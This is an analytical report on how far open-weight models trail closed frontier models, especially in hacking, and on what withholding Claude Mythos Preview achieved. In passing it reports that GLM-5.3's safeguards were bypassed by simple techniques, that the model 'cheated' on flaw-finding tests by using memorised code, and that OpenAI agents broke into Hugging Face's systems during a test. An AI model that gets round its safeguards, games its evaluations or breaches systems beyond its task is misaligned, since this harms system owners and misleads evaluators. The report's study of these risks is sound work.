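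In practice, the largest investors have often extended their lead. Pilz and colleagues note that these investors have raised their spending faster than others, and that their researchers can make improvements that their companies keep secret. A leader's advantage shrinks mainly where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a better one is worth little. Similarly, a better model may be worth little to an attacker if a cheaper one can already break into the target.

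The nine-month rate describes image recognition up to 2022, so it is only a stand-in for the rate in today's language models. The follower in the example waits about 16 months if better algorithms now halve the compute needed every six months, and about 27 months if they halve it every twelve.

More recent figures suggest that algorithms are still improving quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about the same training compute for its R1 update of May 2025 as for V3.2 that December, roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations each. The score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, rose from 142.2 to 146.5. Epoch AI reports that the frontier as a whole, where developers can also use more compute, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or 7 in six months. DeepSeek therefore achieved more than half of the frontier's usual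 six-month gain with almost no extra compute.

But better algorithms alone reduce the compute needed much too slowly to explain how closely some developers trail the frontier. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, after training it with an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations. Three months later, DeepSeek's R1 update matched its score with about an eighth of the compute. At the nine-month rate, three months of better algorithms would have reduced the compute needed by only a fifth. The compute estimates are rough, and benchmarks cover only part of what a model can do. Still, a difference this large suggests that DeepSeek was already more efficient than Anthropic, or that it learned a lot from others.

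### The measured lags

The usual way to measure a lag is to find the first closed model that scored as well as a given open-weight model and count the days since its release. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, does this with a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November 2026. Only closed models had that level of ability during those 64 days. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so somebody relying on open weights was by then 93 days behind.

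Other groups use different tests. AISI compared models on 70 narrow hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated networks. CAISI used tests in five fields, including mathematics and hacking. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used data from METR, a research organisation that rates models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of Epoch AI's index that covers only hacking.

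| Source | What it tested | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | Best available, on average | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | Best since January 2026, on average | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Narrow hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
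| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | Open models in general | 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro, at release | 2 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Amazon Ergo, at release | 6 months |

Some of these differences depend on the date from which the lag is counted. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3 a hacking score of 160, just below two closed models from April, GPT-5.5 at 162 and Claude Mythos Preview at 165. The lag is six to seven months counting back from October, but about four months counting back from 14 August, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. By October the closed frontier had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

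Measuring the lag in months can also make the gap look small. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months, but the average gap in scores was 8 points, which the frontier would take about seven months to cover at its usual pace. One likely reason is that closed models advance in jumps. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, about five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 in November. But GPT-5.5 Pro, a closed model also released in April, scored 159.4, nearly 8 points above Kimi K2.6.

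### Is the lag shrinking?

The trend in the lag depends on the test. In hacking, it fell from 6 to 10 months, for open models released between January and September 2025, to AISI's more recent 4 to 7 months. Epoch AI's general lag grew slightly over a similar period, from three months to four. Raschka's data show no clear trend: Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026.

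Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, showed that a single index can mislead. In June, Dborin fitted a line to the lag on Artificial Analysis' main index and found that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin also repeated the exercise on 18 benchmarks and found that the average lag had stayed just under five months. Raschka published on 3 December and found that the best open model was 93 days behind. Raschka used a different index from the same company because its scores are comparable over time.

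According to Mozilla's figures, the length of task that models can handle doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in less than a year. But developers who improve by learning from the leader have less to learn as they get closer, so there is little reason to expect open models to keep their faster rate.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against using the same benchmarks for every year, because each benchmark suits the models of a particular period. Once most models solve nearly all of an old test, their scores bunch together near the top, and the gap seems to close even if the newest models differ greatly on harder work.

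### How DeepSeek V4 could be two months behind and eight

DeepSeek V4 Pro was released in April 2026. On benchmarks that DeepSeek chose, it was about as capable as closed models released two months earlier. It was five months behind on AISI's narrow hacking tasks and eight months behind on CAISI's broader tests.

CAISI estimated each model's capability θ and each task's difficulty δ, taking the model's probability of success to be σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve rising from 0 to 1. Because this method accounts for difficulty, hard tasks help more in comparing two strong models than easy ones do. On CAISI's scale, V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5, released in the same month, scored 1,260. With that gap, GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the time a task that V4 solved half the time.

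The gap was small on familiar tests. V4 scored 90% on a set of graduate-level science questions, against 96% for GPT-5.5, and was within four points on three mathematics competitions. V4 fell far behind on two tests that CAISI had built itself. It scored 44% at rewriting programs in another language, against 78% for GPT-5.5, and 32% at hacking exercises, against 71%. CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance, so it did not pick them because V4 did badly.

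Developers have reasons to concentrate on public benchmarks. The Interconnects essay points out that these scores directly affect Z.ai's share price, and that many companies buy training data for whichever benchmarks they are behind on. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also explains that private tests can overstate the gap. Testers who want to keep their questions private often run Chinese models through other companies' servers, and a badly configured server can make a model perform worse than it should.

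### Long attacks, budgets and prices

AISI found a wider gap on simulated networks than on narrow tasks. On The Last Ones, the 32-step network that Mythos Preview was first to complete, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence than the results on narrow tasks because it has only a few such networks.

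Unequal token budgets could change the measured lag between models more than most real differences between them would. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* rates each model by the length of the hacking tasks it can solve half the time, measured by how long they would take human experts. When testers gave GPT-5.3 Codex 10 million tokens for each task it had failed, its rating rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. These ratings have recently doubled every 5.7 months, so the extra tokens had the same effect as about ten months of progress. The measured lag of the open-weight model GLM-5 was 5.7 months. AISI avoided this problem by giving every model the same limit, 2.5 million tokens per attempt on narrow tasks. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI still matched each open model to the same closed ones.

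At the developers' advertised prices, the open models cost less to run with the same token limit. A 100-million-token run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4 Pro cost $0.28. AISI notes that real costs may vary, because it ran the open models on other companies' servers.

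An attacker could therefore run V4 Pro about 71 times for the price of one Opus run, which helps only if V4 Pro sometimes succeeds.

AISI also says its results probably understate the open models' maximum ability slightly, because it did not look for the best settings for each model. GLM-5.3's low first score in the Japanese test shows that settings can have more than a slight effect.

### Release dates and training dates

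All these lags are measured between release dates, but some developers wait much longer than others to release a model after training it. According to the Interconnects essay, Z.ai probably releases a model within days, while OpenAI and Anthropic often take months. The essay gives this difference as the most important reason why Chinese models seem so close to the frontier.

Suppose a leader finishes a model in January, tests it for three months and releases it in April. A follower finishes an equal model in July and publishes the weights within days. The measured lag is three months, but the follower was six months behind in training. If the leader had tested for two more months, the measured lag would have fallen to one month without any improvement by the follower.

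The training lag is a better measure than the release lag of how far behind a follower's researchers are. The release lag matters more to most software makers, because they usually cannot use a closed model to find flaws in their own software until its developer gives them access. If a developer gives defenders a model before its general release, they can have more time than the published lag suggests.

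### Kimi K3 and exploit development

A model can be slightly behind the frontier in general ability but much further behind in a dangerous one. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and by Raschka's measure it was only about three months behind when its weights came out. The British and American institutes tested its hacking abilities together shortly after the announcement and found a much wider gap, reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The table adds two results from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*: the US average on ExploitBench, and GLM-5.2's failure to run arbitrary code.

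| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks on which the model could run its own code on the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Steps completed in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The institutes switched off the US models' outer safeguards to measure the models' maximum capability, so members of the public would have got less from them. The institutes also called the assessment preliminary. They based their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone, which covers only exploit development.

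K3 did much better on the simulated network than its average suggests. It completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. The two best closed models succeeded six and seven times out of ten. If K3's true success rate is 10%, an attacker who can run it ten times has about a 65% chance of at least one success. However, the simulated network had no defenders, and on a real network each failed attempt could alert someone.

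Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 could keep track of a long attack and recover from setbacks far better than GLM-5.2, which had solved none of the same challenges. On Irregular's harder set, K3 made progress but had no verified success.

The gap in exploit development soon narrowed. Four weeks after K3, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which scored 54% on ExploitBench and could run arbitrary code on some of the tasks, though it still trailed the leading models. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in Irregular's tests, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. K3's failure is therefore good evidence that general scores are a poor guide to exploit development, but it gives little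 reason to expect open models to stay far behind in it.

### How much do followers depend on the leaders' models?

If followers learn mainly by copying the leaders' answers (distillation), a leader can slow them by withholding its model or detecting the copying. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, has accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable to improve Kimi K3. The Decoder, which reports the accusation, argues that K3's uneven results support it. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would contain plenty of programming and general knowledge but little on exploits. A model trained on them would be strong in general but weak at building exploits, as K3 was.

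That explanation fits the results, but so do others. A company that focused on programming and office work would produce the same pattern. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to advanced Nvidia chips that are subject to US export controls, and more computing power could explain K3's general strength without distillation. The dates limit what Fable could have contributed. By Raschka's count, Claude Fable 5 reached its score on 9 June, 37 days before Moonshot announced K3. That is long enough to fine-tune a model on Fable's answers, but K3's pre-training must have been largely or entirely finished by then. Moonshot could, however, have distilled older Claude models earlier.

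The Interconnects essay makes the best case that distillation is not the main factor. It relies on Z.ai's statement that later training alone produced GLM-5.3's gains. A follower cannot obtain the environments for such training, or the systems that run them at scale, by collecting a rival's answers. The essay credits Z.ai's progress to skilled staff, quick releases, a narrower range of uses to serve and, possibly, purchased training data. But it does not deny that distillation happens. It mentions a recent paper on simple ways to extract the reasoning of closed models, says Chinese companies could use these methods at scale, and calls it puzzling that American developers have not stopped this sooner.

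GLM-5.3 is the more informative case for dangerous abilities. It was much better than K3 at building exploits, apparently because it had practised on suitable tasks. It should have been as weak as K3 if safeguards had kept exploit techniques out of the answers that followers could collect and followers had no other way to learn them. This is only one model, and its training data is secret, so Z.ai may have had some help from a closed model. But the result makes it unlikely that a well-equipped follower would take long to learn to build exploits, even if distillation were blocked.

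Distillation probably helps most with broad knowledge and everyday programming, where the leaders' models answer freely. It could also help indirectly with hacking, because a model that programs better is a better starting point for training on exploits. No one knows how many months distillation saves, because no one has compared a follower that distils with an otherwise equal one that does not. A follower that stopped distilling could still read the leaders' papers, buy from their suppliers and see from their releases which abilities were possible. Its recent speed is therefore an uncertain guide to how fast it would advance if the leaders stopped.

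## What happened after Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build working exploits by itself, but did not release it to the general public. By about 28 August, 143 days later, anyone could download GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that built working exploits almost as often in Anthropic's test. Premise 4, that other developers will reach the point where a restrained developer stopped, therefore held in this case. How much the delay helped depends on how much software people repaired before GLM-5.3 became available and how much harm followed.

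### The limited release

Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and Anthropic did not yet have safeguards good enough for a general release. The company also expected to lose its lead, writing in its 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". It therefore planned to give the model to defenders first, so that they could fix as many flaws as possible before attackers had something similar.

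Eleven other organisations joined at the start, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model, enough for roughly 5,000 searches the size of its earlier search of OpenBSD. It also gave $4 million to organisations that support open-source software.

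Many partners had been using the model for several weeks when Anthropic announced it, so their head start was somewhat longer than the public dates suggest. On 2 June, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing from about 50 partners to about 200 (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

### Who caught up, and when

OpenAI came close to matching Mythos Preview within weeks. Its GPT-5.5, also released in April, became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated network attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It was still far behind Mythos Preview at building exploits. But by 23 June, 77 days after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI had improved a specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that this version was ahead of Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on key benchmarks.

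These models were closed, so a second company reaching the same level did not make the ability available to everyone. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, both companies required organisations to register before using their models best at exploits. An attacker turned away by Anthropic could not simply buy the same ability from OpenAI.

Open-weight models took longer. When GLM-5.2 came out in June, security researchers already worried that it made advanced hacking much cheaper, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). But neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3, announced in July, could run its own code on any of the 41 ExploitBench targets.

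Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 129 days after Anthropic's announcement. It had trained its own model further and had not obtained Anthropic's weights. Axios reported that Z.ai would delay publishing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, and would give selected security partners access in the meantime. On 17 August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models that could hack nearly as well as the most advanced models. Z.ai published the weights after the two weeks, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them.

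Z.ai's arrangement resembled Project Glasswing but was much shorter. Anthropic had found that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, not counting the time users need to install the patch. At that rate, a partner who used GLM-5.3 to find a flaw on the first day would have finished the patch at about the time the weights came out.

### How close GLM-5.3 came

Fasano and colleagues published Anthropic's comparison of GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview on 29 September. In 410 attempts each, GLM-5.3 produced 50 working browser exploits (12%) and Mythos Preview produced 56 (14%). Two equally good models would often differ by that much by chance, so the test does not show that Mythos Preview was better. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 at triggering known flaws. It did less well in other comparisons of building exploits and carrying out longer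 attacks.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Working browser exploits in 410 attempts (Anthropic) | 50 | 56 (Mythos Preview) |
| ExploitBench tasks with the highest level of control, out of 41 (separate tests) | 8 | 16 to 18 (Mythos Preview) |
| ExploitBench score (Z.ai) | 54.4% | 78.0% (Mythos 5) |
| ExploitGym tasks completed within six hours (Z.ai) | 130 | 247 (Mythos 5) |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios completed at least once (Irregular) | 3 of 13 | 9 of 10 (GPT-6 Astra, on a different set) |

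The first two rows can both be right despite their apparent conflict, because a model that succeeds often on a few targets can have the same success rate per attempt as one that succeeds occasionally on many. The tests also used different settings, which greatly affect this model's results. GLM-5.3 was probably close to Mythos Preview, and perhaps a little behind it in the range of targets it could exploit.

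Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has a reason to stress the dangers of a rival's open model, such as the finding that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. But Anthropic also had to admit that a free model had nearly matched Mythos Preview, which it had publicly described as exceptional. The US government's CAISI, which sells no models, had reached a similar conclusion on 17 September. It called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and, according to AsiaOne, put it about four months behind the leading American systems. Mythos Preview had been announced in early April, about four months before Z.ai's announcement.

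The gap between open-weight and closed models had widened somewhat by the time GLM-5.3 arrived. According to eWeek, Mythos 5 completed nearly twice as many ExploitGym tasks as GLM-5.3. An attacker using open-weight models in September therefore had roughly the capability that Anthropic had withheld in April, while the best closed models could do considerably more.

*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes 13 scenarios, based on real incidents, that Irregular used to test what GLM-5.3 could do beyond a single program. The model had to choose a route, carry out steps that depended on each other, and recover when something failed. It completed three of the scenarios, reaching internal services, moving through the simulated networks and extracting the target data. Irregular had seen the same progression earlier in closed models, beginning with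 GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

Irregular also found a reason to be cautious about tests of flaw-finding. In a separate experiment, its researchers planted flaws in open-source code and reviewed the runs in which GLM-5.3 found them. In about 80% of those runs, the model had used code it memorized in training. A model that has memorized the original code can detect a planted change by comparing the two versions, but this wouldn't help it find a flaw that was there from the beginning. The score therefore probably overstates how well the model finds unknown flaws. Irregular had seen closed models do this too, so the problem affects comparisons between models less than it affects the scores themselves.

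### What defenders did before August

Anthropic published its first results on 22 May, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found for version 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

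Those companies were repairing their own products. Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 such projects, and the table shows what had happened to the serious flaws by 22 May.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated serious by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
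| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Some maintainers asked for reports before anyone had checked them, so the rows are not strictly a sequence. If the checked flaws are typical, about 3,900 of the 6,202 are serious, and maintainers had patched about 2% of those.

Anthropic said the number was low partly because most reports were recent and because it could miss repairs that maintainers made without announcing them. But it also accepted that maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked it to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to design patches.

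Software makers usually get 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder makes it public. For flaws reported by 22 May, that period ended by 20 August, about eight days before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. The delay was just long enough for the usual process to handle the first 530 reports, provided the maintainers could keep up.

Most of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger still had no recorded fix more than two months after attackers could download GLM-5.3. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) describes a critical review by the security company VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. About 4% therefore had a recorded fix. This is a lower share than in May, although the two counts cover different sets of flaws. The ledger may also miss fixes that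 partners made in their own products.

Anthropic's spending may have made this worse. It committed 25 times as much to credits for running the model as it donated to open-source organisations, although there were too few people to check reports and write patches. A programme with fewer scans and more paid maintainers might have fixed more flaws. That would have been hard to know in advance, and credits are cheaper for Anthropic to give than cash.

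Defenders did not always need Mythos Preview. Within three weeks of launching a security tool for business customers, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7, an available model, had helped patch more than 2,100 flaws. Axios noted in June that researchers could already find many of the same flaws by other means. Z.ai said its GLM models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel.

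Given these figures, Project Glasswing deserves less credit, but the case for withholding the model is stronger. Defenders can repair a flaw without the exploit that an attacker needs. Until late August, they could search for flaws with models that anyone could use, while attackers had no open-weight model that was good at turning flaws into exploits.

The restrictions hindered some defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the summer break-in by OpenAI's agents because the American models' safeguards blocked its requests. Hugging Face could run an open-weight model without permission, which is one of the benefits Z.ai claimed for its release. In October Anthropic replaced the original Glasswing arrangement with three levels of access for qualifying security professionals.

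### Firefox and the patch gap

Fixing a flaw can help attackers. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so when a programmer fixes a flaw, anyone can read the new code before Mozilla sends the update to users. A skilled reader can work out what was wrong and attack people who still have the old version. Security researchers call the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users the patch gap. In the past, few attackers could exploit it, because working backwards from a fix took a lot of time and expertise.

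*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), from Epoch AI, tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this work. The researchers wanted to imitate an unsophisticated attacker. For each new version of Firefox, they gave the model only information that was public on the day of release and let it work offline for up to 48 hours. To succeed, the model had to produce a web page that took a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor doing anything except opening the page.

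GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and computing cost about $1,000 per version. For the most recent versions, the model needed a flaw that was not yet public as well as the published fixes. The team reported that flaw to Mozilla, which repaired it in Firefox 159 on 27 October.

The $1,000 price excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including early tests and building a realistic environment. An attacker starting from nothing might also need to spend a good deal before the first success. After that, attacking every weekly release for a year at $1,000 each would cost about $52,000. A criminal group could afford this, and could recover the money if it stole enough from visitors to its page. It would still need to attract those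 visitors and make use of what it stole, and the experiment tested neither step.

The team spent about another $100,000 trying the same approach with GLM-5.3 on Google's Chrome, but it failed. The team does not consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. It named Kimi K3.1 Pro as a candidate, and Moonshot published that model's weights five days later.

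Mozilla's 271 fixes did not make Firefox safe, since a cheaper model broke into six later versions, partly with a flaw that Mozilla had either missed or introduced afterwards. But their timing now looks more valuable, because Mozilla published them in spring, when no open-weight model was known to be able to build exploits like these. If GLM-5.3 had already been public, attackers might have had a few days to exploit each fix. Withholding Mythos Preview let software makers publish many repairs while few people could turn them into attacks.

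Ament and colleagues advise software makers to keep each fix private until they can deliver it, and to deliver it sooner after writing it. Firefox and Chrome already update every week, which may still be too slow against an attack that takes less than two days. Keeping source code secret offers less protection than it used to. Anthropic has shown that Mythos could work out fixes in Windows from the compiled program, though Epoch AI has not tested whether open-weight models can do the same.

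### Black October

In the second half of October, security researchers and companies disclosed so many critical flaws that people began calling the month "Black October". The disclosures included PHP2Shell, as well as flaws in GitLab, a service programmers use to store and manage code. Nathan Lambert, who writes the blog Interconnects, describes the episode in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) and cites a newspaper report that emergency security teams were struggling with the workload. At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance stopped withdrawals because it suspected hackers had stolen billions.

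It is difficult to tell whether AI caused any of this harm. A disclosure means that someone has found a flaw and made it known, so successful work by defenders would also produce many disclosures. Lambert considers cryptocurrency theft a poor indicator because thieves were robbing exchanges long before these models existed. Attackers also had AI before GLM-5.3. In the week that Z.ai announced the model, Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents.

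Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded that year by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, but found that the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%.

If the share of flaws that attackers exploit is the same in both years, they have already exploited about twice as many in 2026 as in all of last year. At 1.4%, 100,000 flaws would include 1,400 exploited ones, whereas last year's total would include fewer than 700. The damage has not necessarily doubled, since one flaw may affect a single company and another may affect thousands. But a constant share doesn't support the view that defenders have absorbed the whole increase.

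Nobody has published evidence connecting a large part of this to GLM-5.3. Such evidence would be hard to get, because an attacker who runs an open-weight model on private machines leaves no record with the model's developer. Black October also came soon after OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-6 Astra, while Anthropic and others were still reporting many flaws, so the dates alone are not enough to tell these possible causes apart.

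### Would an open Mythos have been "more or less fine"?

A few weeks before Black October, Lambert had argued that the alarm in April was exaggerated. By then, GLM-5.3 had reached the level of ability that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release, and its weights had been public for over a month. Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert wrote that the world would probably have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Mythos Preview in April. Lambert expected that more attacks would have followed and harmed society, but by speeding up existing trends rather than causing a sudden collapse.

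Several people had predicted worse. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, said on 10 April that it would be "an actual disaster" if the model reached criminals or hostile states. Anthropic wrote that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected attackers to learn of previously unknown flaws in nearly all software, and wrote, "It would be chaos". Lambert considers this the most reasonable of the three descriptions, though the chaos has so far mostly affected companies that run large digital services.

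These warnings were about attackers having the model in April. GLM-5.3 arrived in late August, after the makers of browsers, operating systems and network equipment had spent months on repairs. A quiet September is therefore weak evidence of what an open release in April would have done. A month is also a short time to look for harm, because attackers need time to build a new model into their methods and victims may not discover or report a break-in for months.

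Lambert could reply that if only about 4% of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger had a recorded fix in November, repairs can hardly be the main reason that no disaster happened. Most of those flaws were still there when GLM-5.3 came out, and attackers seem to have left most of them alone. The reply has some force. It suggests that attackers are often held back by a lack of time, interest or a way to make money from a flaw, rather than by the difficulty of finding one.

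However, a count of flaws gives each one the same weight. Attackers gain much more from a flaw in Firefox or Windows than from one in a library that few people use, and the large software makers were among those who repaired the most. The 271 fixes in Firefox may have prevented more harm than thousands of fixes elsewhere would have. To settle the matter, someone would have to run GLM-5.3 on the old versions of the software and check how many of the flaws repaired between April and August it could find and exploit. This test is feasible because the old versions still exist, and it would measure the value of the delay better than another count of patches.

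In April, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) predicted that attackers would increasingly exploit known but unpatched flaws over the following months, raising the risk of large disruptions and data breaches. This forecast is easier to check. The estimated doubling in exploited flaws loosely fits its first part, although VulnCheck's figure does not show how many of those flaws already had a patch.

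Lambert returned to the claim on 30 October and largely stood by it, but nervously, and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. Lambert thought the software industry would have to make expensive changes to how it worked, and gave more credit to those in the AI safety community who had described a period of instability without predicting a catastrophe. The Firefox experiment did not change Lambert's mind, because a working exploit is only one of several things needed to cause harm.

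Restraint can be useful even if the original claim is true. Lambert accepted that an open Mythos would have led to more attacks, so a delay can prevent some of them. The disagreement is mainly about how much a delay helps. A column in Lawfare argues that governments should instead prepare for everyone having a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, because keeping such models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". That fits what happened to Mythos Preview, as a prediction about the long run. But Anthropic never planned to keep such models from bad actors permanently, and the column's advice to improve security across government and business takes time, which a delay can provide.

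### Biology and stronger models

A delay is unusually useful in software because Mozilla can repair a flaw once and send the repair to some 200 million people. There is no equivalent for a new pathogen. Governments would have to develop vaccines, build stockpiles and improve ventilation, and 143 days would be enough to start such work but seldom to finish it. The same delay might therefore achieve much less in biology. It could also be worth more per day, if each day brought forward a defence against something that could kill millions. The Mythos case does not show which is true.

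Other companies may also not catch up as quickly in biology as they did in hacking, because they would often have to wait for laboratory results. The few months since August provide a little evidence about hacking, because attacks happen every day, but almost none about a kind of attack that might happen once in a century.

The mild outcome so far is only weak reassurance about stronger hacking models. GLM-5.3 failed against Chrome and completed only three of Irregular's 13 scenarios, so the outcome may have been mild partly because the model was not good enough. If the lag AISI measured in summer holds, an open-weight model with the abilities of GPT-6 Astra will appear in the first months of 2027. Unless maintainers work much faster than they did this year, thousands of the flaws Anthropic has already reported will still be unfixed by then.

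## Would a pause by the leading developers prevent a more powerful model?

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but unveiled a more powerful model, Mythos 5, in June, so its decision not to release one model had not stopped it from training the next. A voluntary pause could cover training as well as release, but it would bind only the developers who joined, and another developer would probably overtake them eventually. The time gained would depend mostly on how fast the others could progress without the leaders.

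### What a developer can stop

The word "pause" covers at least three decisions, which have different effects.

| The developer stops | It can still | Outsiders no longer get |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing new models | Train stronger models and use them inside the company | A new model to use, attack or copy |
| Training larger models | Improve the models it has, by further training and scaffolding | Anything built on a larger model |
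| Capability research | Sell its existing models, buy chips and study safety | The developer's new methods |

Even if the leading developers pause, people keep the open weights they have downloaded, installed chips keep running, anyone can still read the published methods, and other developers continue their work.

A developer that only withholds its models gives attackers nothing new, but the models can still do damage from inside its laboratory. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in summer 2026 were running in an OpenAI test. The developer can also use a withheld model to build its successor. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. If so, the gap between what a company has and what the public can see could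 grow quickly while the company withholds its models.

A halt to training larger models would not have covered GLM-5.3, which Z.ai says came entirely from further training on the same base model as its predecessor. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 was aimed at that kind of training. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it intended to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold on 19 August. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected to release a new model soon and said the pause would affect later ones. GPT-6 Astra came out in September.

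Capability research is the hardest of the three to stop, because somebody has to decide what counts. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want to limit the computing power that companies spend on improving their models. They would count only some of what an AI company does, even though counting everything would be simpler, so that companies can use the remaining computing power for safety work and for giving outsiders access to models. But a company under such a limit has a reason to relabel its capability research, so Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless activities than miss ones that speed up progress.

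### One developer is enough

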